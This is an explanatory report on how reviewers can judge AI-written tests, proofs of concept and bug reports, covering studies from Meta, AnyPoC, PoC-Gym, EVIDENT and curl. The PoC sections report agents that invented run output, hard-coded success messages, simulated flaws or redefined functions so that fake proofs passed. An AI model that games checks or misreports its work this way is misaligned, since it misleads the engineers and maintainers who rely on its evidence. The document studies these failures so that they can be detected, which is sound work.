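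Written explanations can also leave people with nothing to check. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals the results of eight AI data analyses, with a description of the methods but no code. They warned participants in every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the best performers a bonus. Participants still missed many serious flaws, and there were some flaws that nobody found. One participant complained that there was no data to back up the results and "we're just supposed to trust" them.

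The layout of the AI's explanation affected how many participants noticed one flaw. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this when the explanation was a paragraph. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed when the explanation listed the steps separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternatives to each step. The extra text may have made the flaw harder to spot. None of the participants could run anything, so the study can't compare these layouts with executable evidence.

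### Judging the expected result

An artifact can be short and executable and still be hard to judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied assertions, the statements inside a test that say what must be true of a result. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with descriptions of what each should do. One function, `common`, returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. A model had written this assertion about its result, `ret`:

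```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion looks plausible, but it keeps duplicates from the first list. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it requires `[1, 1]` when the correct result is `[1]`. A test with this assertion would fail on a correct function.

Each programmer judged ten assertions. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they were only about one and a half times as likely to accept a correct assertion as an incorrect one. They were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

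Some assertions came with a comment that explained them in plain English. Overall, the comments made no difference to participants' accuracy. When a comment misdescribed the assertion, participants were less accurate than when the comment was correct, and more confident than when there was no comment.

This complicates the explanation based on the effort of verification. Researchers have proposed assertions as a way to spare people from reading code, since assertions are much shorter. But a general assertion covers every possible input, so a programmer checking it has to think of an input for which it is wrong. Each of TiCoder's questions concerned a single input, and everyone asked to confirm or reject the `Hello_world` test saw that it was wrong. The studies used different people and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from using concrete inputs. They do suggest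 that a reviewer who supplies a test should make it as specific as possible and write out the expected value.

Kaufman and colleagues also told participants to assume that the function was correct, so if it disagreed with the assertion on some valid input, the assertion had to be wrong. A judge who receives a failing test doesn't have this advantage, because they can't assume that the code is correct.

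## Failing tests sent to engineers at Meta

When an engineer changes working code, the judge can compare the new version with the old one. Meta uses this comparison to look for bugs in changes to its own software. Language models write tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one, so each test shows that the change altered what the program does. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, required a test that fails on the old code.

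Becker and colleagues describe Meta's system and its first results. They call most software tests hardening tests, which pass when they are written and stay in the codebase to guard against later mistakes. Meta's catching tests are meant to fail immediately. A catching test and the change it fails on can't both be added to the codebase, so the engineer has to fix the change or discard the test.

A weak catch is a test that fails on a code change, and a strong catch is a weak catch that fails because of a real bug. The terms come from *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. In Meta's system, a weak catch must also pass on the version before the change. A computer can find weak catches by running tests, but picking out the strong ones raises the oracle problem again, because most changes are supposed to alter the program's behaviour and a test run doesn't show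 which alterations the engineer wanted.

### From a code change to a failing test

Suppose an engineer wants the `average` function to skip missing values, which Python represents as `None`, and changes it to this:

```python
def average(xs):
    xs = [x for x in xs if x]
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The condition `if x` removes every `None`, but it also removes every 0, because Python treats both as false. The average of 0 and 4 used to be 2 and is now 4.

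Meta's "intent-aware" method would handle this change as follows:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from the code and the engineer's title and summary. Here, the purpose is to skip missing values.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong. One risk is that the new code also drops zeros.
3. For each risk, the system creates a faulty variant of the old version, called a mutant. One mutant would be the old `average` with zeros removed.
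4. The system generates a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant, such as `assert average([0, 4]) == 2`.
5. It runs the test on the engineer's actual change. If the test fails, it is a weak catch.

The mutants are guesses about what the engineer might have done wrong. They don't have to match the real bug exactly, because a test that detects one fault often detects related ones. Becker and colleagues base this on decades of research into mutation testing, the practice of judging tests by whether they detect deliberately inserted faults. But if the real bug is unlike any of the listed risks, all the tests may miss it.

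A simpler method, called "dodgy diff", ignores the purpose and risks of the change. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change.) It treats the changed code itself as the mutant and generates tests that distinguish it from the old version. For `average`, it could produce the test with 0 and 4, or one that requires `average([None, 4])` to raise an error. Both pass on the old code and fail on the new code, but the test with `None` is a false alarm, because the change is meant to make `average` accept `None`.

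Generating all these tests takes a lot of computing power, so Meta runs the system overnight on spare capacity, and only on the previous day's changes that another model has flagged as high-risk.

### What 22,126 tests produced

Becker and colleagues compared the two methods with tests from Meta's existing hardening tools, which had no information about the change. One tool, TestGen-LLM, normally writes tests for code that no existing test reaches. The other, ACH, writes tests that detect mutants. The researchers also examined tests that ACH had discarded because they failed on the change.

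| Source of the tests | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| TestGen-LLM, any test that passes on the old version | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, only tests that reach untested code | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not given |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
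| Discarded tests that had failed on the change | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not given |

All 13,001 discarded tests had failed on a change, but only 29 of them passed on the version before it. The other failures were no evidence that the change had broken anything. Running a test on both versions is therefore a very effective first check, and it takes little compute.

The paper's main claim about these numbers is that methods that take the change into account produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening tests do. That is roughly right when they are compared with ACH or with TestGen-LLM's stricter setting. Compared with TestGen-LLM's easier setting, the two change-aware methods together produce only about twice as many weak catches per test.

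The fourfold increase was in weak catches, which are only tests that fail on the change, and almost all of them were false alarms. Becker and colleagues do not report how many real bugs each method found. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) nevertheless presents the increase as an increase in bugs found.

Becker and colleagues compare changes that engineers accepted with changes that engineers abandoned, reverted or sent back for more work. With the intent-aware method, weak catches were more common among accepted changes (17.0%) than among the others (about 11%), the opposite of what we would expect if a failing test were a good sign of a bad change. With dodgy diff, the rate was about 11% for both groups. Becker and colleagues suggest that accepted changes were more complete and so gave the tests more new behaviour to detect, but they warn against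 reading much into such a small difference. The labels are also rough, since engineers abandon changes for many reasons. Still, these figures give a judge no reason to distrust a change just because one of these tests fails on it.

### Why most failures were false alarms

In October and November 2025, Meta engineers went through 600 weak catches by hand to find out why tests failed when the code was fine. They listed the patterns they saw, but the review was informal and they did not count how often each cause occurred.

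Some tests had a faulty setup. A unit test often replaces a database or another part of the program with a stand-in, called a mock, which returns prepared answers. The models often wrote mocks incorrectly. Even a mock that works on the old version can fail on the new one if the engineer changed which function the code calls. The models also made mistakes in the code that supplies a test with its input data.

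Other tests depended on details that a programmer should be free to change, such as how many times a function is called or the order of entries in a collection. For example, a test that requires `average` to call `sum` exactly once fails if an engineer replaces the calculation with `statistics.mean`, even if every result stays the same. Some of the generated tests also checked which parts of a program other code may use.

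Tests also sometimes failed because the program that runs them broke or a web server was down. A test can pass on the old version and then fail on the new one if the fault starts between the two runs.

Finally, many tests detected a change that the engineer had intended. If an engineer removes a variable or changes a function's return type, a test written for the old version can fail. In other cases, the new code raised a "not implemented" error because the engineer had added the outline of a function and planned to fill it in later.

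A program can recognise a crashed test runner from the log, but to recognise an intended change it needs information about what the engineer was trying to do. The system infers this only from the code, title and summary. Becker and colleagues say that emails, task descriptions and discussions between engineers could improve the inference, but the first version did not use them.

### Rules, models and the 98% figure

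Meta turned the patterns into a rule-based filter called RubFake, which looks for them in the change, the test and the record of the run. RubFake also has rules for signs of a real bug. One applies when a value changes from true to false although the engineer did not touch the expression that defines it. Another applies when the engineer meant only to refactor the code, or reorganise it without changing what it does. Nearly any change in behaviour is then suspicious, and the old version is a good guide to the correct result.

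The second filter uses several language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the failure reveals an unexpected bug. Each model receives the test, the result of the run, the code change and its inferred purpose. One score is based on how confidently Llama answers yes or no. Another is the median of the models' ratings of high, medium or low likelihood. The models also write explanations, which human reviewers can read side by side.

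Meta discarded the weak catches with the lowest model scores, which reduced the number that people had to review by about 70%. In a test on 600 weak catches, more than 98% of the failures that the models labeled false alarms with high confidence were false alarms.

Becker and colleagues warn in a footnote that this precision is less impressive than it looks. Almost all weak catches are false alarms, so a filter that dismissed every one would also have high precision. They consider the 70% saving the more important result, and believe they lost no real bugs by discarding the lowest-scoring cases.

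The 98% figure can't confirm that belief. If the filter discarded 70% of 600 weak catches, or 420, then at 98% precision about eight of those would be real bugs, as many as engineers confirmed in the whole initial deployment. The actual precision was above 98%, so the loss may have been smaller or zero, but there were so few real bugs that even a tiny error rate could lose a large share of them.

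The researchers also checked whether the filters' scores differed between accepted changes and the rest. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in five of six comparisons for failures from dodgy diff, but in only one of six for failures from the intent-aware method. The paper's conclusion overstates this as "strong agreement with human labels". The labels record what happened to a change, and a change can contain a bug unrelated to the failing test.

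RubFake agreed with each model score slightly less often than expected by chance about which failures were false alarms. Becker and colleagues think the filters probably pick up different signs and are best used together. That is possible, but low agreement could also mean that one of them is often wrong, and the available labels are too rough to show which.

### Eight bugs from 41 messages

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about weak catches in their changes. Eight (19.5%) confirmed a real bug. Meta analysed these cases in detail and concluded that four of the bugs would have caused severe failures in production. Engineers responded to two of the other bugs by adding protective code and to the last two by abandoning their changes.

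The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. It gives eight bugs in most places but seven in one passage, even though the 19.5% rate in that passage fits only eight. It also gives the share of severe bugs as 43% in one place, although four out of eight is 50%. Three out of seven is 43%, so the seven and the 43% are probably left over from an earlier draft.

The rate is uncertain because the team sent only 41 messages, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. The team also looked through the weak catches first and contacted an engineer only when a case seemed promising, so the share of real bugs among all weak catches must be much lower. A fully automatic system that sent every weak catch to an engineer would raise far more false alarms.

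Selection may also explain why so many of the bugs were severe. Becker and colleagues expect 5% to 20% of bugs to be serious in general, and attribute the higher share here to the model that picks out high-risk changes. But people then chose which cases to pursue, and may have preferred those that looked serious. Becker and colleagues say the numbers are too small for strong claims.

The engineers who had written the changes decided whether the new behaviour was a bug. Some of the 33 who did not confirm a bug may have been wrong, and the paper reports no independent check of their answers. Because nobody knows how many of the 41 claims were true, 19.5% is not a confirmation rate in the sense used for other judges.

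### Asking about the behaviour before showing the test

The team first sent engineers a short chat message, not the failing test. The message described how the behaviour had changed and asked whether the engineer had intended it. For the faulty `average`, the message could be "The average of 0 and 4 used to be 2 and is now 4. Is that expected?" Engineers needed to look at the test only if the change surprised them.

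Becker and colleagues found that engineers could answer such a question much faster than they could understand test code. Engineers reported that dismissing an intended change took a few minutes at most. The message also arrived while they still remembered the change well, though the overnight schedule meant it could arrive the next day.

The time needed depends on what has changed. In the paper's simplest example, an expression that used to be true is now false. Suppose the expression decides whether a user may see a photo. Without having to read a test, an engineer who has just tightened the privacy rules will recognise the new result immediately, and one who was only renaming variables will know that something is wrong.

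Becker and colleagues contrast this with a large data structure where some elements now appear in a different order. The engineer may never have thought about the order. To learn whether it matters, they might have to find all the code that reads the structure and check whether any of it relies on the old order. Becker and colleagues say that dismissing such a report typically takes orders of magnitude longer than dismissing the true-or-false one.

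They conclude that Meta can afford about ten times as many false alarms per real bug when the question is as simple as the true-or-false one. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a company is willing to spend *B* minutes dismissing false alarms for each real bug it finds, and each dismissal takes *c* minutes. It can then tolerate *B* ÷ *c* false alarms per bug, so the share of reports that are real bugs has to be at least:

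lowest tolerable share = *c* ÷ (*c* + *B*)

With an invented budget of 60 minutes per bug, the limits are:

| Time to dismiss a false alarm | False alarms allowed per real bug | Lowest tolerable share of real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 1.6% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 50% |

Meta's 41 messages included about four false alarms for every confirmed bug. If engineers dismissed each false alarm in five minutes, they would spend roughly 20 minutes on false alarms per confirmed bug, which is very little if half of the bugs are severe. If each dismissal took an hour, they would spend more than four hours per bug and might start ignoring the messages. These estimates leave out computing costs and the time Meta's reviewers spent choosing the cases.

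RubFake accounts for this by giving a likely bug a higher score if the engineer could quickly dismiss a false report of it. When two failures are equally likely to be real bugs, the system ranks the one that is easier to explain higher. This saves time, but it makes the system less likely to report bugs in complicated data, some of which may be serious.

The test is useful even if the engineer never opens it, because Meta's message describes what happened when both versions ran. The engineer then only has to decide whether the difference was intended. This only works if the description is accurate. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, wrong explanations of assertions made programmers less accurate, and a wrong summary of a failing test could mislead an engineer in the same way.

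When a question takes only seconds to dismiss, an engineer in a hurry may dismiss it by mistake, answering that a change is expected because it sounds like something the new code would do. This risk is greater when an AI agent wrote the code and the engineer has only skimmed it. Becker and colleagues make the opposite point about AI-written code, that a surprising result teaches engineers about code they did not write, even if it is a false alarm. Both could be true, since only the engineers who are surprised look more closely.

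The advice rests on the team's experience with a few dozen messages. Meta did not run an experiment comparing engineers who saw the question first with engineers who saw the test first. But the advice fits the results of TiCoder, where programmers did well when they had to confirm or reject the result for a single input.

### From trial to routine use

In the trial, people examined hundreds of weak catches to find a handful of bugs, although Meta (2026) wrote in a February summary of the system that catching tests need human review only when they actually catch a bug.

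Thummala, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Catching Bugs Before They Land* that the tests had become part of Meta's infrastructure by the end of October 2026. The system still uses the intent-aware and dodgy-diff methods, then filters the failures with rules and a group of models. Meta has kept human review and aims to involve engineers less often for weak catches. Thummala and colleagues write that the tests help engineers catch more bugs with less work and a smaller chance of false alarms.

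They argue that running code can catch kinds of bugs that AI reviewers, which read code and comment on it, might miss, though it takes more computing. The 2025 trial doesn't show how large that advantage is, because no AI reviewer commented on the same changes. A good reviewer might have found some of the eight bugs by reading the code, just as a careful reader could notice that `if x` drops zeros.

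## AI-written proofs of concept for true and false bug reports

Meta's catching tests work because each change has an earlier version to compare it with. A report of a long-standing bug has no such version, so the reviewer has to show the bug in the current program. For a browser or a database, the reviewer usually does this with a proof of concept (PoC).

Zhao and colleagues tested how far a judge could rely on PoCs written by AI agents. They gave agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports and asked them to produce a valid PoC for each or say that this was impossible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a PoC for 92 of the 96 false reports, and OpenAI's Codex produced one for 82.

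The reports concerned seven widely used programs, including Chromium, Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Half came from an AI bug reporter that the researchers had built, which searched the rest of the code for mistakes that looked like ones already fixed. The other half came from the programs' bug trackers, where users had filed them and developers had confirmed or rejected them. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex, neither of which is now among the strongest models.

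### Artifacts that only look like evidence

Zhao and colleagues checked every PoC by hand and counted every PoC for a false report as invalid. They do not say how many were standalone imitations of the program, how many relied on an unrealistic setup and how many failed because of an unrelated error. Agents also sometimes invented the output of a run or stopped before properly running the finished PoC.

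When the reported bug is real, a PoC can also look successful without reaching the flawed code. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write PoCs for 20 known security flaws in Java software. In 338 runs, the agents produced 116 PoCs that looked successful, meaning that they finished normally and printed an agreed success message. In some runs, the PoC also had to reach a point in the code that an analysis tool had picked out. Only 65 of the 116 reached the code that contained the flaw.

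Gezgin and colleagues read the other 51 to see what had gone wrong. Some had the expected result written into them, and some simulated the flaw in their own code. Others produced the expected effect by using the software normally, which is like proving that a lock is faulty by opening it with the key. In another group, the check for success was itself broken. An innocent version, for a false claim that `average([5])` crashes, might look like this:

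```python
try:
    average([5])
except ZeroDivisionError:
    print("Bug confirmed: division by zero")
print("Bug confirmed: reached the faulty line")
```

The function correctly returns 5, and the script prints "Bug confirmed" anyway. A judge who reads only the output would accept the claim.

When the agents had no suggested path through the code to follow, the weakest of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, claimed success most often, on 18 of the 20 flaws, but it reached the faulty code in only five. GPT-5 claimed success on 17 and reached the faulty code in nine. Even the counts of five and nine may overstate success, because a PoC can run the faulty code without triggering the flaw. The researchers also knew where each flaw was because the software's developers had already fixed it, whereas someone judging a new report does not have that information.

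A PoC can also alter the program it is supposed to test. *SmartPoC* (2025), which deals with bug reports about programs that run on blockchains, warns that a model may redefine a key function so that its PoC succeeds. Before running the PoC, the system removes any such changes it detects, and it bases its verdict on checks made during the run. Experts agreed with more than 98% of its confirmations, but this figure doesn't measure how many real bugs it failed to confirm.

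### Fact-checking, generating and re-running

AnyPoC, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, divides the work among three agents:

1. An analyser reads the report and the code, and rejects the report if its factual claims are wrong.
2. A generator tries to trigger the bug. Once it believes it has succeeded, it has to run the finished PoC again and save the output. It may give up at any point.
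3. A checker decides what output would show the bug, then runs the PoC itself in a fresh environment. It sees the report, the PoC and the saved output, but not the generator's reasoning, and has instructions to trust its own run over the generator's.

The checker also rejects PoCs that depend on unrealistic conditions. A person reviews whatever is left.

One false report shows why the analyser comes first. It claimed that a call to copy zero bytes in Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, broke the rules of the programming language Rust. The code did contain the call, but the analyser found two versions of Rust's documentation that differed on this point, and worked out that the rule had changed and the call was now allowed. Running the call could not have shown whether the report was true, because the dispute was about what Rust permits.

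In another case, a report claimed that a program stored a large number in too small a space, corrupting it. The generator submitted a PoC with evidence. The checker chose a particular error from a bug-detection tool as the sign of a real failure. It ran the PoC in several settings and rejected it because the error never appeared.

A proof of concept can show a slowdown as well as a crash. AnyPoC found that, for one kind of text-to-number conversion, Firefox's JavaScript engine tried a fast method that always failed, then fell back to a slow one. The results were correct, so an ordinary test would have passed. The PoC timed the affected conversion at 165 milliseconds and a similar one at 5.

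### What the existence of a PoC is worth

Suppose a judge knows only that an agent has produced a PoC and has no time to inspect it. How much should this raise the judge's confidence in the report? By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on how often the agent produces PoCs for true reports compared with false ones. This table counts every PoC, valid or not, so it doesn't depend on the researchers' opinion of any of them:

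| Agent | PoCs for 96 true and 96 false reports | Likelihood ratio | Human-reported only: PoCs for 48 true and 48 false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 94 and 92 | 1.02 | 46 and 45 | 1.02 |
| AnyPoC using Claude | 68 and 14 | 4.9 | 29 and 8 | 3.6 |
| Codex | 87 and 82 | 1.06 | 41 and 40 | 1.03 |
| AnyPoC using Codex | 63 and 4 | 16 | 27 and 1 | 27 |

A PoC from plain Claude Code or plain Codex gives the judge almost no evidence of whether a bug report is true. A PoC from AnyPoC raises the odds that the report is true about fivefold or sixteenfold, depending on the model.

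The sample of false reports behind the right-hand columns favoured AnyPoC. The researchers drew the 48 false reports from the AI reporter at random from those AnyPoC had rejected in an earlier bug hunt, which excluded any false report it had wrongly accepted then. They confirmed by hand that the 48 were false. On the second run, AnyPoC still produced PoCs for six of them using Claude and three using Codex.

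The 48 true reports from the AI reporter may also have favoured AnyPoC, since the researchers had used it to find real bugs among the reporter's claims. Using Claude, AnyPoC produced a PoC for 39 of these reports, compared with 29 of the 48 true reports from the bug trackers.

The human-reported half avoids this selection. There the ratio falls to 3.6 for AnyPoC using Claude and rises to 27 for AnyPoC using Codex. The 27 is based on a single PoC for a false report, and one more would have halved it. AnyPoC has a clear advantage over the plain agents in both halves, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

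Some of the human-reported "false" bugs may also have been real behaviour that the developers considered acceptable. A PoC could demonstrate such behaviour and still count as invalid, because the study has no category for a valid PoC of a false report.

### How much came from running the code

Averaged over the two models, AnyPoC rejected 87 of the 96 false reports. The analyser rejected 62.5 of them from reading alone, the generator gave up on 18, and the checker rejected 6.5. Most of the improvement therefore came before there was a PoC to run. An agent asked only to check the facts rejected many of the false reports, although an agent asked to produce PoCs for them nearly always did so.

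The checker's share looks small partly because it received so few false reports. On average, the generator passed it PoCs for 15.5 of them, and the checker caught 6.5. Without it, a person would have had to deal with those 6.5 as well. But the checker let through more than half of the worthless PoCs, even though it re-ran them in a fresh environment. A script that imitates the bug or prints a success message regardless will do so in any environment, so the checker has to detect this by reading the script.

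With Codex, the analyser rejected more false reports at the start than with the other model, which saved money but also led it to discard more true ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test each agent on its own against the false reports, so it is unclear how well a good fact-check would have done without a PoC.

### True bugs without a PoC

AnyPoC gave up on 28 of the 96 true reports using Claude and 33 using Codex. Plain Claude Code gave up on two. A judge who insisted on a PoC would seem to lose many more real bugs with AnyPoC, but most of Claude Code's PoCs for true reports were worthless:

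| Agent | True reports with a valid PoC | With an invalid PoC | With no PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 |
| AnyPoC using Claude | 62 | 6 | 28 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 |
| AnyPoC using Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 |

If the judge inspects every PoC and rejects the invalid ones, AnyPoC loses fewer real bugs than the plain agents. Invalid PoCs also take time to inspect, and AnyPoC using Claude produced far fewer of them than Claude Code. Of its 82 PoCs, 62 were valid, compared with 43 of Claude Code's 186.

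AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report as Claude Code ($5.02 against $2.42 with Claude), so the researchers also ran Claude Code twice to match the price. The two runs together produced valid PoCs for 56 true reports, fewer than AnyPoC's 62, and left 366 PoCs for a person to review.

Even so, AnyPoC using Claude produced no valid PoC for about a third of the true reports, and for half of the true reports from the bug trackers. When it produced no PoC at all, the odds that the report was true fell to about a third of their prior value. That is a good reason to review such a report after the others, but a weak reason to close it.

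Some of the losses probably occurred because huge programs are difficult to work with. The generator keeps notes on how to build and debug each program and can reuse them for later reports. In a separate run without the analyser, it produced valid PoCs for 65 of the 96 true reports with these notes and 56 without them.

### From 2,700 reports to 121 bugs

Half of the reports in the experiment were true, a much larger share than in practice. By February 2026, the AI reporter had made 1,214 reports about the seven programs, of which 48 (4%) were true.

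At that rate, if the ratios of 4.9 and 16 held for all the reporter's claims, a report with a PoC from AnyPoC would have about a 17% chance of being true using Claude and 39% using Codex. A developer would still have to inspect about six PoCs for each real bug with Claude and two or three with Codex, compared with about 25 using plain Claude Code, which is hardly better than picking reports at random.

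Zhao and colleagues did this in a larger bug hunt covering 12 programs. Their reporter made roughly 2,700 reports, mostly false or duplicates, and three authors used AnyPoC to narrow them to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of these, with the other 13 awaiting a decision, and had fixed 92. The developers also added 46 of the PoCs to their test suites, which suggests that those PoCs tested the real program in a way its developers found reasonable.

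Zhao and colleagues contrast this with a campaign in which Anthropic hired six security companies to go through 1,900 possible vulnerabilities. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic was looking only for security flaws, which can take longer to assess. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how many hours their three authors spent or how many PoCs they looked at.

Newer models have made such pipelines more productive. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 previously unknown security flaws in Firefox 150. The system builds and runs its own test cases before it reports a bug. But a count of real bugs can't show how much the tests helped, which depends on how many false reports they removed and how many real flaws they missed.

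### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which asking more AI reviewers for an opinion, which is often easier than running a program, failed badly. Agarwal was using AI agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption library, and one agent reported that OpenSSL responded differently to two kinds of tampered message. An attacker might have been able to use such a difference to learn secret information.

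All ten agents assigned to review the claim endorsed it, including one running on a stronger model. Elsewhere in the paper, Agarwal puts the number at more than 80, which is how many agents he deployed in the whole OpenSSL campaign. Another agent, starting afresh, then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two cases that should have given different results gave the same one, so the flaw did not exist.

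The reviewers all wrongly assumed that something true of the original message was also true of a tampered one. Agreement among ten similar models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviewers. Agarwal cites earlier research in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. He also blames a habit carried over from reviewing the written C++ standard, where agents had only text to reason about.

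A failed attempt to demonstrate a bug usually proves little, but this one was decisive because the claim was about a specific difference between two kinds of message, and the test compared exactly those two. Three test cases would have been little evidence against a vaguer claim that OpenSSL leaked information somehow.

Agarwal then required an empirical test before reporting any security flaw, but this led to a different error. A PoC for another encryption library, wolfSSL, seemed to confirm a leak but had detected a value it had computed itself. He added a rule that a PoC must measure what the target program does.

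The agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in an image-colour library because they believed that triggering it required an input of at least 174 megabytes, which seemed unrealistic. An agent with different instructions later triggered it with a 4.8-kilobyte input, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. AnyPoC's checker also rejects PoCs that seem unrealistic, so it could reject a real bug for the same reason.

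These cases come from a 31-day campaign by one expert, Agarwal, who kept changing the procedure as he went. The agents and tests rejected about 79% of some 171 candidate flaws, but Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected candidates were real flaws, or how much the testing requirement contributed.

### Leaving the verdict to a program analyser

Dismissing a bug report with certainty requires showing that no run can trigger the bug, which is harder than producing one run that does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder problem with a system called EVIDENT.

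EVIDENT checks warnings from tools that scan code for possible errors. Most of these warnings are false alarms. Frama-C/Eva, a program analyser, can work out the range of values a piece of code might handle and sometimes prove that an error is impossible. It can't analyse the whole Linux kernel precisely enough to be useful, so a language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the relevant part of the kernel for analysis. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the analyser proves that the error cannot occur in the harness.

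The model can still cause a wrong verdict by writing a bad harness. If its harness for `average` supplied only lists of one to ten numbers, the analyser would correctly find that the harness never divides by zero, but the real function would still crash on an empty list. This is a subtler version of the problem with a PoC that tests its own copy of the program.

Li and colleagues guard against it in two ways. The model may choose where an input enters the harness but not its range, so an integer has to cover every value its type allows. EVIDENT then checks that nothing in the harness has narrowed the range and that the analysis reaches the line named in the warning without skipping a step. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness. If the repair doesn't work, the warning stays.

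The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android's kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two systems in which a language model makes the final decision: Codex with access to the kernel's source code, and BugLens, which was built to filter warnings. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the results were:

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) |
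|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex with instructions to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

With three other models, EVIDENT removed 78 to 98 false alarms and again dismissed no real bugs, while BugLens dismissed between 4 and 17. With GPT-5.5, BugLens had higher overall accuracy because it removed more false alarms. It classified about 76.5% of the warnings correctly, compared with about 71% for EVIDENT. But about one in ten of the warnings BugLens dismissed was a real bug, which a developer who trusted its verdicts would have missed.

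An AI filter and a human reviewer had both already missed one of the real bugs. The tool had warned that a driver might write past the end of an array. A size check just before the write made this look impossible, but the check did not work for every value a user could supply. The analyser considered all such values and kept the warning.

The restrictions on the model mattered. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and nothing checked its harness, the system removed 116 false alarms but lost nine bugs, eight of them because the model had chosen too narrow a range. With full ranges but no further checks, it lost one bug. In another variant, GPT-5.5 received the finished harness and the analyser's result and made the final decision. It lost four bugs that the analyser had kept and removed slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT.

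EVIDENT might still lose some bugs. The researchers based its checks on mistakes they had seen models make, and developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, though with harnesses from a different model. Losing none of 40 bugs is also compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 9%. And 39 of the 40 came from one scanning tool, so EVIDENT might lose other kinds of bug more often.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for a person to inspect, including all 40 real bugs. These 98 are unconfirmed, since the analyser may have been too imprecise to rule out the error, so the developer still needs a PoC or a careful reading of the code for each one.

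## Open-source maintainers and the demand for a reproducer

Every warning that EVIDENT can't dismiss still takes up a developer's time. In open-source projects that developer is often a volunteer, while anyone with an AI model can send in reports with almost no effort. Many projects therefore ask for a reproducer, meaning steps or a test case that let someone else see the reported bug happen.

The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring files over the internet, with about 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

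### curl before and after its bounty

From 2019, curl paid people who reported genuine security flaws. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them by July 2025. About 20% of that year's submissions so far were "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

Many of the bad reports described bugs that a model had made up. The first entry in Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, is marked critical and claims that someone had disclosed online the code changes for a known vulnerability. No test of curl could confirm or refute that. Other reports were long, including one of 736 lines in the last week of 2025. One of the nine submissions that week was genuine, according to a message to the project's mailing list (Stenberg (2025),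 in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*), and some of the others took substantial time to disprove.

The curl project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Anyone the team banned could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also moved them from HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports, to GitHub, then moved them back on 1 March because GitHub's system lacked features the team needed. Stenberg wrote that submissions had fallen substantially by then.

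It soon grew again, but the reports were better. In April, the Finnish electronics magazine ETN wrote that 15% to 16% of the reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and about another third described other real bugs. The last row of this table is a single batch that Anthropic sent in November.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | not given | more than 15% | not given |
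| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | not given |
| April 2026 | about 7 a week | 15–16% | about a third |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

curl's figures can't isolate the effect of reproducers on the recovery, because too much else changed at the same time. Without a bounty, people had less reason to send in guesses. Experienced security researchers were using AI more effectively. The models also improved, and better models were better at writing test cases. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, dates the change from poor reports to too many good ones to spring 2026.

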